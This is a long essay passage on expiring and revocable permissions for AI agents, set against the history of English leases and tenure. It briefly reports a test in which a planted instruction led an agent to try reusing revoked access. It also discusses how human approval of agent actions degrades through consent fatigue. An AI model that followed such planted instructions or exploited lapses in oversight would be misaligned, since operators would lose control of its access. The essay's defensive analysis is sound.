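Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew a grant. Both gave the agent the same initial access and the same grants at the same points. In ten runs, the agent completed its task under both systems. Each run included an attempt to reread something after its grant should have ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other system allowed them all.

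This is a small test, and the paper treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility rather than independent samples. The rereads were also harmless under the task contracts. A further check used six scripted attempts to change something through an old handle. All six succeeded on the system without revocation, and none succeeded on PORTICO. The results were the same in six cases where a live AI model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse its old access. Those cases included changes to a code repository's history or settings and requests to outside websites.

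Such clean results are to be expected, since one system cancels the handles and the other leaves them working. They are good evidence that the mechanism works as Santos-Grueiro intended, but little evidence of how often an ordinary agent would try to reuse access it no longer needed.

Closing grants can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. In 42 pairings of a model with a task from a real code repository, agents completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some agents didn't ask again. But in a separate run of 14 tasks on real repositories, the agent completed all 14 under both systems. With three newer models on three tasks each, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed every task under both systems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one of the three under both.

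How well PORTICO works depends on the task contract. When Santos-Grueiro removed the rule that made the second file available, the agent could not do that part of the work. When he gave the agent the file from the start, there was no temporary grant to end. To test a faulty contract, he made an off-limits note available, and PORTICO let the agent read it. He did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. Contracts for coding tasks can reuse templates, and eight templates covered all 70 of his test tasks, but PORTICO has not been tested on databases, browsers or office software, which an invoice assistant would use.

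### Why an event needs a latest date

English judges would not have accepted PORTICO's terms in a lease, because "until the tests pass" sets no latest end date. For the same reason, the thirteenth-century law treatise *Bracton* classifies a grant of land that lasts until the holder has taken £40 from it as a freehold rather than a term.

For agents, though, the grantor often cares about the event itself. With a task trigger, the grantor doesn't have to estimate when the work will finish, as they would when setting a date. This works only if the event happens and the system detects it.

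The Walworth Road strip shows the risk of relying on an event alone to end a grant. Similarly, if a permission lasts until a data migration closes and the company quietly abandons the migration, nobody may ever mark it as closed, and the permission stays in force.

As Lord Templeman suggested to the council, the grantor can set a fixed term and let the event end it early. The company could give the agent access until the migration closes or until 30 June, whichever comes first. PORTICO does something similar. A grant can also close at the end of a phase or of the whole run, so the file doesn't stay open indefinitely if a test never passes. Microsoft's access packages, which bundle permissions, can set an end date for longer-lived access.

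The wartime leases suggest when to rely on an event and when to rely on a date to end a permission. Under the 1944 Act, the end of the war only gave each side the right to end the lease by notice, while the ten-year limit ended it without notice. If a company has software that can detect the end of a task, that event can end the permission directly. If it depends on a busy project manager to report that the task is over, the permission will often last until its expiry date.

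### Subleases and sub-agents

A tenant can let the land to somebody else, but cannot give away more time than he has left. In *Milmo v Carreras* (1946), which the UK Supreme Court has cited, the Court of Appeal held that a sublease lasting as long as the rest of the lease, or longer, is really a transfer of the lease. The tenant has kept no time at the end for the land to return to him. If he has three years left and grants a "sublease" of four, the new holder takes over the lease for the remaining three.

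Agents also pass work to other agents. An invoice assistant might start a sub-agent to compare prices in a set of contracts. The sub-agent needs access to those contracts, but it should not keep that access after the assistant loses its own. The common protocols do not ensure this by themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) concludes that the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, help systems work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation.

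*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a parent can pass on a permission only if its own is in force, allows further delegation, and covers the whole period of the child's. The child's permission also ends when the parent's does, even if its own end date is later.

Suppose the invoice assistant has permission to read the contracts folder from 9:00 to 17:00. At 14:00 it starts a sub-agent and requests four hours of access for it. That access would last until 18:00, an hour past the assistant's limit, so the system rejects the request. The assistant then requests three hours, and the sub-agent gets access until 17:00. At 16:30 the sub-agent needs a new access token. Its tokens usually last an hour, but under Watson's rule this one must expire at 17:00.

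Suppose the company revokes the assistant's permission at 15:20, which also ends the sub-agent's permission. If the sub-agent received a one-hour token at 15:00, a service that checks only the expiry time will accept it until 16:00. To reject the token sooner, the service has to check whether the permissions behind it are still valid. Without that check, a 15-minute token issued at 15:15 would limit the delay to ten minutes.

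The company might also have directly given the sub-agent a separate permission to read the folder, in which case the sub-agent can continue after 15:20. Choi and colleagues point out that these two situations look identical before then, because the sub-agent can read the folder in both. The system needs a record of who granted what, not just a list of who currently has access, to determine what should happen after a revocation.

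The number of possible combinations of grants grows quickly as a chain gets longer. If the company grants a permission to the first of ten agents and each agent passes it on to the next, there are 45 possible extra grants that skip at least one step in the chain. Any combination of these leaves every agent with the same access today, but different combinations can lead to different results after a revocation. There are 2^45 such combinations, or about 35 trillion. The system still needs only 45 bits to record which combination exists, one for each possible extra grant.

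Agents are poor substitutes for that record. Choi and colleagues gave four AI models short extracts from the history of grants and asked whether an action should go ahead. The cases came in pairs with opposite answers, and a model had to get both right to score. With the extracts alone, the models got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16. The extracts could leave out the grant that mattered, so the low scores don't necessarily mean the models reasoned badly. Similarly, a sub-agent that has only a summary of its parent's instructions may have no way to tell that its access should have ended at 15:20.

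## How renewal decides which permissions survive

In September, the invoice assistant still had two permissions it no longer needed, one for the contracts folder and one for payments. If the company had granted each for 90 days, the first would have come up for renewal in June and the second in September, and the company could have dropped both. It could also have kept both if a busy clerk had clicked "extend" on every reminder.

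Whether an end date removes a permission depends on the renewal process. A company that sets one up has to choose what happens if nobody acts, who decides, what evidence they see and how often they decide. These choices affect each other. For example, asking people to decide more often can make them less careful each time.

### Access packages for agents

Administrators can give agents permissions through access packages in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access. An administrator puts a set of permissions into a package once and can then assign it to many agents with the same needs, such as customer support agents. A package can include group memberships, administrative roles and permission to call other programs.

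Suppose the company makes a 90-day package for the group that can open the contracts folder. According to Microsoft, the process would go like this:

1. The assistant requests the package itself, or its sponsor requests it on the assistant's behalf. An administrator can also assign the package directly.
2. The request goes to the approvers the company has chosen, in one, two or three stages.
3. If they approve, the assistant gets access with a start date and an end date.
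4. As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the assistant's sponsor, if it has one.
5. The sponsor can ask for an extension, if the company's policy allows extensions. This can trigger a new round of approval.
6. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends on the end date.

The last step is the most useful part of the design because an agent loses its access if its sponsor forgets about it, whereas a standing permission would stay in place. But an assistant that people still rely on can also be cut off if its sponsor is on holiday when the notice arrives.

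Splitting the decision between a sponsor and an approver also makes sense. The sponsor probably knows what the agent does but wants it to keep working. An approver has less at stake and usually knows less. If the company doesn't require fresh approval for extensions, the sponsor's request is enough to extend the permission.

When a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft automatically passes the role to the sponsor's manager. Somebody is therefore always responsible for the agent, but the manager may never have heard of it. When she gets a notice about its access to a contracts folder, she has to guess whether to extend it. Doing nothing and letting the access expire is safer for security, but extending it is less likely to cause complaints.

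A package also comes up for renewal as a whole. If the company had put the mailbox and the payments system in one package, a sponsor who wanted the assistant to keep reading mail would have had to renew its access to payments too. Smaller packages avoid this but produce more notices.

These steps specify who decides and when, but the company has to work out what an approver should look at. Companies can also require sponsors to confirm periodically that they still need an agent. Microsoft (2026) said in a May question-and-answer session that people still did these reviews manually and that it planned to automate more of the work.

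The sponsor has no right to an extension, because the company can write a policy that rules out extensions. English landlords had similar freedom until Parliament gave many tenants a right to renew.

### Certificates that renew themselves

Software renews website certificates with almost no human involvement. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name, and it expires on a set date.

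These certificates are getting much shorter. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The forum is a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for the change, as did 25 of the 30 certificate authorities that took part, while the other five abstained. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the dates:

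| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The forum is also cutting how long a certificate authority can reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, plans to shorten its certificates' lifetimes earlier than required. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the maximum for its usual certificates will fall from 90 days to 45 by February 2028, and it already offers six-day ones.

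The forum's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable over time. An owner may sell a domain, for instance, and still have a working certificate for it. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but revocation works only if several parties act, and some act late or not at all. Browsers enforce expiry dates much more reliably. This is also a good argument for end dates on agents' permissions.

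If certificates last 47 days, a website needs about eight a year. This is manageable because a program on the web server can request each new certificate and prove again that it controls the domain. If the domain has changed hands, the old owner's program fails the check and the old certificate runs out.

But the check doesn't cover whether anyone still needs the website. A company might set up a site for a 2023 trade fair and forget about it. As long as the server runs and somebody pays for the domain, the program will keep renewing the certificate. That is reasonable for certificates, whose purpose is to show who controls a domain.

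Proof of identity alone would be a poor way to renew an agent's permissions. The invoice assistant could prove every morning that it was the same software on the same server, and so keep access to the contracts folder that it doesn't need. Exchanging a refresh token has the same weakness. Automation makes frequent renewal easy only when it depends on facts a computer can check, and a computer usually can't check whether a permission is still needed.

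### How many unneeded permissions remain

The simple arithmetic below uses illustrative numbers, not measurements from a company, to show how the term and the quality of the reviews work together.

Suppose a company grants *L* new permissions a month, each for a term of *T* months. At the end of each term, a reviewer either renews the permission for another term or lets it expire. Let *r* be the chance that the reviewer renews a permission nobody needs any more.

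On average, the need for a permission ends halfway through a term of *T* months, so the permission stays in force for another *T*/2 months before anyone reviews it. Each review then renews it with probability *r*, so it lasts an average of *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r*/(1 − *r*) extra terms. An unneeded permission therefore lasts an average of *T* × (1/2 + *r*/(1 − *r*)) months.

In the long run, about *L* permissions become unneeded each month, because each new permission eventually outlives its purpose. The number of unneeded permissions in force at any time settles near:

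*L* × *T* × (1/2 + *r*/(1 − *r*))

For example, a company might grant ten new permissions a month for three-month terms, with reviewers who miss half of the unneeded ones. On average, an unneeded permission then lasts 1.5 months until its first review and one extra term after that, or 4.5 months in total. The company has about 45 unneeded permissions at any time.

The table also shows the number of reviews, assuming that the company needs each permission for a year on average and that reviewers always renew the needed ones. There are then 120 needed permissions in force. The number of reviews a month is the total number of permissions, needed and unneeded, divided by *T*.

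| Arrangement | Chance of renewing an unneeded permission | Unneeded permissions | Reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month term | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Three-month term | 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| Three-month term | 0.9 | 285 | 135 |
| One-month term | 0.9 | 95 | 215 |
| One-month term | 0.97 | 328 | 448 |
| No end date, removed 24 months after need ends | – | 240 | None scheduled |

Even perfect reviewers leave 15 unneeded permissions in force, because they review each one only at its end date. Poor reviewers leave far more, and they also have more reviews to do, since each permission they wrongly renew comes up for review again.

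Shortening the term from three months to one cuts the number of unneeded permissions by two thirds if reviewers stay as careful as before. But they would have more to review and might rush. In the table, reviewers who caught 10% of unneeded permissions at each three-month review catch only 3% at each monthly review. The company ends up with more unneeded permissions than it had under the three-month term and does over three times as many reviews. Reviewers would have to catch about 3.4% each month to keep the number of unneeded permissions the same.

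Expiring permissions can also do worse than permanent ones. With a three-month term, reviewers have to catch about 12% of unneeded permissions at each review to do better than a company that sets no end dates but cleans up after 24 months. That threshold depends on the 24-month figure. If nobody ever cleans up, the company gains another ten unneeded permissions every month, and almost any review is better.

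The formula assumes that new permissions arrive at a steady rate and that nobody revokes them between reviews. It also assumes that every unneeded permission has the same chance of renewal each time, which is probably too optimistic. A permission with an obscure name that confused the reviewer in March will probably confuse her again in June, and by then she can see that somebody approved it before.

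This matters a lot when *r* is high. Suppose reviewers renew half of the unneeded permissions with probability 0.82 and the other, more confusing half with probability 0.98. The average is still 0.9, but with three-month terms the total settles near 818 instead of 285. If reviewers always renewed some kinds of permission, the total would never settle.

The number of unneeded permissions also depends on what happens when a sponsor ignores a renewal notice. Suppose sponsors ignore 40% of their notices and, when they do respond, keep 80% of the permissions they no longer need. If access ends by default, an unneeded permission survives only when the sponsor responds and keeps it, so *r* is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. If access continues by default, the ignored permissions survive too, and *r* rises to 0.88. With three-month terms and ten new permissions a month, the company would have about 43 unneeded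 permissions if access ends by default and 235 if it continues.

The formula doesn't count the agents that stop working when access ends by default. If the same sponsors ignore 40% of the notices about permissions their agents do need, those agents will lose access.

### How carefully people review

Companies have reviewed their employees' access for years, partly because regulators demand it, but the results are not encouraging. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they looked at. Baumer and colleagues also asked ten specialists, who estimated on average that 22.8% of access in medium and large organisations is excessive.

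If that estimate held for the organisation in the case, its reviewers caught at most about one in 19 of the excessive permissions, and *r* was around 0.95. With ten new permissions a month and three-month terms, the formula would give 555 unneeded permissions. The calculation is rough because it combines one case with specialists' guesses about organisations in general. But the reviewers could have caught at least half of the excessive permissions only if no more than 2.4% of all permissions were excessive, which seems unlikely.

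People review permissions much better when somebody tells them what each employee needs. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to act as a head of marketing. Each reviewed the same 160 permissions, half of them excessive, with a one-page description of what every team did. The review took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission.

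One group had no option selected in advance. The reported averages imply that its members left about 20 of the 80 excessive permissions in place, so their *r* was about 0.25. They also wrongly removed about eight of the 80 permissions that employees needed. The task was easier than a real review, partly because half the permissions were excessive and nobody would lose access. Still, the one-page description probably accounts for a good part of the large gap between 0.25 and 0.95. Real reviewers often face permissions with unhelpful names and no explanation.

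Reviewers, like administrators who leave old permissions alone, risk more blame for removing access than for keeping it. Baumer and colleagues point out that a reviewer who wrongly keeps a permission shares the blame with everyone who approved it before her.

People who supervise AI agents face many more requests. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which an agent asks so often that its user clicks "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack in which a thief with a stolen password keeps sending login requests to the owner's phone until the owner approves one.

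Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

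Anthropic was explaining why it would replace most of these prompts with an automated check, so the results suited its case. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment. Even so, catching one dangerous command in seven is a bad result, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from consent fatigue.

Applying the formula to these rates shows how shorter terms can backfire. Reviewers who catch 17% of unneeded permissions every three months leave about 161 in force. If monthly reviews tired them so much that they caught only 5%, they would leave about 195. This is a possible risk more than a prediction, because nobody has shown that reviewers tire over months as these testers tired over a session.

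There is some evidence of a slower change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for about seven months who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments they left on specific lines fell by 22%.

The agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their code. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient overall. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is consistent with declining attention, but better code would also need fewer comments.

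Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, come closest to testing whether people give agents access they don't need. They asked 203 people to train an imaginary personal assistant and decide what data it could share with other tools. Some requests were for data the task did not require. Participants agreed to share such data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary.

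These were first-time requests in an imaginary setting, not renewals. Still, the second figure suggests that better information would fix only part of the problem, because some people say yes even when they can see that the agent doesn't need the data.

Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a company asks its sponsors to renew every permission monthly, they may similarly start asking for permissions with no end date.

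### Improving the reviews

A renewal notice could show when the agent last used each permission. The sponsor would see that the assistant hadn't opened the contracts folder since April, and could let that permission expire without much thought. Usage records are easy to collect, but relying on them can lead to the same mistakes as ending permissions through disuse. A permission the agent needs once a year can look unnecessary, while one it uses every day to produce work that nobody reads can look necessary.

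Recording why the company granted the permission would help with those cases. A note such as "For the auditor's review of old contracts, due to finish in May" takes a few seconds to write in March and makes the decision in June easy. The note serves the same purpose as the one-page description in the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, but it won't show whether the company has since found another use for the access.

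Better screens seem to improve the efficiency of access reviews more than their accuracy. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, designed a new display for these reviews and compared it with two commercial systems, using 340 participants. The new display made reviews more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

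Companies could also review low-risk access less often, so that reviewers can focus on the rest. Suppose eight of the ten new permissions each month are low-risk, such as reading a public calendar, and two are high-risk, such as sending payments. If the company reviews all of them every three months with an *r* of 0.9, it has 228 unneeded low-risk permissions and 57 unneeded high-risk ones. It then moves the low-risk ones to yearly reviews. With fewer permissions to check, reviewers get better at judging the high-risk ones, and *r* for those falls to 0.5.

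The number of unneeded high-risk permissions drops from 57 to nine, and total reviews fall from 135 to 95 a month, but unneeded low-risk permissions quadruple to 912. This is a good trade only if those permissions really are low-risk, and the risk of an agent's permissions is harder to judge than it looks. Permission to read a customer list and permission to send email may each seem harmless, but an agent with both can send the list to a stranger.

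Asking users fewer, broader questions may also help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. NIST mentions a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions instead of approving each step. But people may well reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't mean they were checking for excessive access.

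Requiring a reason for each renewal should make people stop and think. The specialists that Baumer and colleagues interviewed expected this to improve decisions but also to annoy people. One had tried it and found that a user "just put question marks for every note" to get past the check. Agents weaken the requirement further, because an agent that requests its own access can write a plausible reason in seconds, and a sponsor can have an AI model do the same.

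Another option is to preselect "remove", so that the reviewer has to change the answer to keep a permission. Baumer and colleagues tried this with a second group, which revoked an average of 77 of the 160 permissions, compared with 68 in the group without a preselected answer. By the same calculation as before, this group left about 16 excessive permissions instead of 20, but wrongly removed about 13 needed ones instead of 8. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. A third group, with "keep" preselected, revoked about as many permissions as the group without a preselected answer, perhaps because people already tend to leave things as they are.

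Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. Such runs are easy to detect, and the check would have caught the clerk who clicks "extend" on everything. Rotation is riskier for agents' permissions, because a new reviewer, though less jaded, is also less likely to know what the agent is for.

Software could take over some of the decisions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, far more than the human testers did, and its performance did not decline over long sessions. But the commands in that test were visibly dangerous. An unneeded permission to read the contracts folder looks the same as a needed one, and software can distinguish them only if it has a record that the audit has finished.

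Wu and colleagues instead trained a model to predict what each user would decide. It matched people's firm decisions ("always share" or "never share") 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% for always predicting "share". Limiting the model to the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but would leave people to decide the other three quarters themselves.

A predictor like this could save a sponsor a lot of clicking, but it counts as accurate whenever it matches the user's decision, even if that decision is wrong. If it were trained on the decisions of the clerk who extends everything, it would learn to renew the assistant's access to the contracts folder.

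## How fixed terms turned into lasting rights

A clerk who extends every permission for another 90 days effectively gives the company's agents permanent access. English landlords have done much the same. Several kinds of landholding began with a limited term, or with no security at all, and became rights that the grantor could no longer take back.

### Bishop Oswald's leases

Oswald became bishop of Worcester in 961 and leased out a great deal of the church's land, mostly to relatives, clergy and thegns (landed men who served a lord). His usual term was three lives. The tenant held the land until he died and could leave it to two heirs in turn, and after the third death it returned to the church. Almost all of the 78 leases in *Worcester leases, by date*, which run from 957 to 996, are Oswald's. The arrangement was already old. Robinson, in *St Oswald and The Church of Worcester*, describes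 a grant from about 800 in which an earlier bishop gave a priest one estate for his own life and one heir's, and another for his own life and two heirs'.

In 963 Oswald leased four hides in Warwickshire to a man named Wulfric. (A hide was, in theory, enough land to support one household.) The king and the ealdorman of Mercia, who governed the region for him, consented, and sixteen clergy witnessed the lease. Its full text is in the Electronic Sawyer, an online catalogue of Anglo-Saxon charters. In the Latin part, Oswald grants the land to Wulfric *æternaliter*, or "eternally", but then lets him leave it to two heirs of his choice, after whose deaths it returns to the bishop. The scribe used Old English to describe the boundaries and to restate the term as "three men's day".

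"Eternally" makes no sense in a lease for three lives. The scribe probably took it from the standard wording of permanent grants, as a programmer might copy a settings file without noticing that it has no end date.

Oswald otherwise took good care of his records. He even sent King Edgar a memorandum about his leases. Brown's *Charters leases writs similar documents* dates the memorandum to between about 963 and 975.

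Some of the land does seem to have come back. Oswald leased five hides at Cutsdean to Wulfheah in 977 and leased the same amount there to a different man, Æthelmund, ten years later. But land also stayed in families because the bishop granted new terms. Oswald leased one estate to his brother Osulf in 967. In 988, only 21 years later, he renewed the lease for his nephew Ælfwine, with new heirs to follow. A thegn called Cynelm first held land at Kinsham as loanland, lent by the church for a time. In 984 he received it as bookland, land held by charter, which usually gave a tenant more say over who held it next.

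Three lives could easily last sixty years, so many of these leases would have run out under later bishops and kings. By 1086, when William the Conqueror's officials compiled Domesday Book, the sheriff Urse d'Abetot and other Normans held a good deal of Worcester's land as the bishop's tenants. Hemming, a Worcester monk who copied out the church's charters around that time, blamed its losses of land on Danish invaders, then royal officials and tax collectors, and most recently the Normans.

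Bengeworth is a messy example. Electronic Sawyer's *S 1341* is a charter of 980 in which Oswald leases the estate to three successive holders, after whom it returns to the church. Historians disagree about whether the charter is genuine. A later bishop gave part of the disputed land to a relative, whose lands went to Urse after the Conquest. Worcester then spent years in a lawsuit with Evesham Abbey over Bengeworth and a neighbouring estate. Under the settlement of 1086, the abbey kept the land and the bishop kept only a lord's right to military service from it.

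The records don't reliably show how much land returned to the church. A lease to a new tenant could mean that the church had recovered the land, or that somebody had taken it over and the bishop had settled for leasing it to them. Many of the documents are also suspect. Robinson explains that churches wrote replacements for charters that had burned, and sometimes for charters that had never existed. The historian Julia Barrow has found at least 25 forgeries among the 155 charters in the older part of Hemming's manuscript.

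Foreign kings also conquered England twice in the century after Oswald's leases, which would have strained any system of landholding. Worcester is therefore better evidence that recovering land depends on the grantor's strength when the lease ends than that leases for lives were bound to become permanent.

### Copyhold

Villeins had no protection in the king's courts, but their successors ended up with something close to ownership.

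The lord's steward recorded each change of tenant in the roll of the manor court and gave the new tenant a copy of the entry. By the late fifteenth century people called this form of tenure copyhold. Formally, the land went back to the lord when a tenant died or sold his holding, and the lord granted it afresh to the next tenant in return for a payment called a fine. In many manors, however, custom determined who the next tenant would be, and the heir expected to receive the land.

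A copyholder held land "at the will of the lord, according to the custom of the manor". Over time, judges gave more weight to the custom and less to the lord's will. In 1467 and 1481 two chief justices, Danby and Brian, said that a copyholder who had performed his services could sue a lord who threw him out. By the end of the sixteenth century the royal courts regularly protected copyholders.

The lord could still try to price an heir out by demanding an enormous fine. If custom fixed the amount, he couldn't raise it, and inflation reduced its real value. If custom left the amount open, the courts required it to be reasonable, and they eventually treated two years' value of the land as the usual limit. For a holding worth £20 a year that changed hands every 25 years, a £40 fine each time gave the lord only 8% of the land's value over that period.

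Some copyholders held land only for the lives of named people, usually three, and had to pay the lord to change the names. They were generally in a weaker position than tenants whose heirs could inherit.

A series of Acts from 1841 made it easier for copyholders to buy out the lord's rights, and the Law of Property Act 1922 turned the remaining copyholds into freehold or long leases at the start of 1926. By then the lord's will had meant very little for centuries. His own records had helped to weaken it, because the copy from his court roll was the tenant's best proof of his right to the land.

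### Church leases

Sixteenth-century bishops sometimes granted very long leases to courtiers and relatives, which left later bishops with little income. Acts of 1559 and 1571 generally limited leases by bishops, cathedrals and colleges to 21 years or the lives of three named people. But tenants could renew before the old lease ran out, and they commonly paid for a new 21-year lease every seven years.

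Suppose a bishop has let a farm at its old rent of £10 a year, although it is now worth £100 a year. Seven years into the lease, the tenant offers a fine for a new 21-year term. He already has fourteen years left, so he is paying for seven extra years at a discount of £90 a year, starting fourteen years from now. That discount is worth about £115 today at 10% interest, or about £263 at 5%.

If the bishop refuses, he keeps collecting £10 a year for another fourteen years, and he may well die before they end. If he agrees, he gets a lump sum now and can expect another in seven years. His successors pay for this, because they never get the farm back at its full value. They lose especially heavily if he accepts about £115 for years that are worth £263 at a lower rate of interest, and customary fines tended to be nearer the lower figure.

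The Elizabethan Acts capped the length of each lease but did not limit how long one family could hold the land. Refresh tokens likewise put no limit on the total length of access when the server sets no end date for the user's authorization.

By the nineteenth century some families had held church land for generations. They bought, sold and mortgaged their leases as though renewal were certain, although they had no legal right to it. When reformers proposed in the 1830s to let the leases run out and use the money for the church, the tenants objected strongly. In 1851 Parliament let them buy the church's interest and told the officials in charge to take account of claims based on the long practice of renewal. The tenants could therefore use a practice that had suited both sides to bargain for better terms.

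### Parliament and the right to stay

The Landlord and Tenant Act 1954 gave business tenants a legal right to renew their leases. Battensby explains in *Security of tenure* that they can stay in their premises when the lease expires and renew it unless the landlord establishes one of a limited number of grounds for refusing. These include serious rent arrears and plans to redevelop the building. If the two sides can't agree on a new lease, a court can set its terms, including a market rent. The landlord can therefore charge a market rent but may be unable to choose the tenant.

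The landlord and tenant can agree to exclude the lease from these rules if the landlord first gives the tenant a formal warning and the tenant signs a declaration. If the landlord gets this wrong, the tenant may gain a right to stay. Local Government Lawyer's *Business tenancy renewal rights* warns that landlords can create a protected lease by accident.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing this system and considered abolishing the right to renew, making it compulsory, or giving it only to tenants whose leases opted in. According to Ashfords' *Law Commission consultation 2026*, the commission provisionally decided in June 2025 to keep the present arrangement. A second consultation, which closed in September 2026, covered a proposal to raise the limit for excluded leases from six months to two years. This would remove many shorter leases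 from the scheme, but the existing rules still apply.

Homeowners with long leases gained stronger rights. The Leasehold Reform Act 1967 let many people with long leases on houses buy the freehold or extend the lease by 50 years. Later legislation gave flat owners a right to extend their leases, by 90 years according to Farleys' *Leasehold reforms under the Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024*. The 2024 Act provides for extensions of 990 years.

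The 2024 Act would also make extensions cheaper by removing marriage value, an extra charge on leases with 80 years or less to run. Suppose a flat with a short lease is worth £240,000, the landlord's interest is worth £30,000, and the flat would be worth £300,000 with a long lease. Extending the lease creates £30,000 of additional value, and the landlord normally gets half. The leaseholder pays £45,000 under the present rules but would pay £30,000 without marriage value. (This leaves out legal costs and the small interest that the landlord keeps.)

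Much of the *Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024* still isn't in force. Under section 124, a few provisions began automatically two months after the Act passed. Since January 2025, leaseholders have no longer had to wait two years before extending a lease or buying the freehold. Chambers' *What do you need to know about the Leasehold Freehold Reform Act* adds that it has been easier for leaseholders to take over the management of their buildings since March 2025.

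The 990-year extensions and the new price rules have not yet taken effect. *'Fixing' the Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024's enfranchisement regime* (2026), a government explainer, lists several mistakes that Parliament has to correct first. For example, a loophole would let some leaseholders avoid paying the correct price, and some resident-run management companies could become insolvent because they couldn't recover their costs. Nockolds' *Leasehold Reform* reports a High Court challenge to the removal of marriage value and permission to appeal against the decision.

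The government introduced a Commonhold and Leasehold Reform Bill on 19 November 2026 to make the corrections and further reforms. Under commonhold, people own their flats outright and run the building together, so there is no lease to expire. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Historic move to dismantle leasehold and transform homeownership* (2026) gives the expected dates, which depend on Parliament passing the Bill.

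| Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No two-year wait to extend a lease or buy the freehold | In force since January 2025 |
| Easier for leaseholders to take over management | In force since March 2025 |
| 990-year extensions and no marriage value | In the 2024 Act, but not in force |
| £250 yearly cap on ground rent | In the new Bill, expected in 2028 |
| Modernised commonhold | In the new Bill, expected around 2029 |
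| Ban on the sale of new leasehold flats | Planned for around 2031 |

The Bill would also abolish forfeiture, which lets a landlord end a long lease early if the leaseholder breaks its terms. Ground Rents Income Fund's *Commonhold and Leasehold Reform Bill Update* notes that the capped ground rent landlords can collect would fall to a peppercorn, effectively nothing, after 40 years.

Private renters have also gained more lasting rights. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 replaced most fixed-term private tenancies in England with periodic ones from May 2026. It also ended "no-fault" evictions, in which a landlord didn't have to give a reason. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Renters' Rights Act Could Spur Landlord-Tenant Disputes* expect stronger protection for tenants and more disputes.

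### Land that did come back

Many fixed terms ended on time. From the seventeenth century, London's big landowners let plots to builders on long leases, often of 99 years by the Victorian period. The builder paid a low ground rent and put up a house at his own expense. When the lease ended, the landowner got the plot back, along with the house.

John Nash's Regent Street was built around 1820 on Crown land. When the leases ran out about a century later, the Crown had the street rebuilt, and almost nothing of Nash's work survives there. The Grosvenor family also rebuilt much of Mayfair in the late nineteenth century as leases ended. These landlords had good records and professional surveyors, and they stood to gain whole streets of valuable buildings.

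Leases that expired without dispute left less evidence than those that ended in a lawsuit or an Act of Parliament, so fixed terms probably turned into lasting rights less often than the history of land law suggests.

But enforcing the end date could provoke a reaction. In south Wales, many families lived in houses built on 99-year leases from the late nineteenth century. As those leases neared their end, the families faced losing homes that they or earlier leaseholders had paid for. Their situation was a large part of the case for the 1967 Act, which originally let many leaseholders buy the freehold for roughly the value of the land, without paying for the house again. The trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate, which included much of Belgravia, challenged the Act at the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 1986.

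### Which causes apply to agents

Most of the tenants who gained lasting rights had put money or work into their property. One of Oswald's tenants paid ten pounds for a lease, builders paid for whole houses, and shopkeepers spent years attracting customers to a particular address. An agent has nothing to lose, but the company using it may come to depend on it. In its first year, the invoice assistant works alongside a clerk who can do the job by hand. By its fourth, the clerk has left, the suppliers send everything to the assistant's mailbox, and nobody remembers the old process. The company can still let the permission expire, but it would then have to rebuild part of its accounts department.

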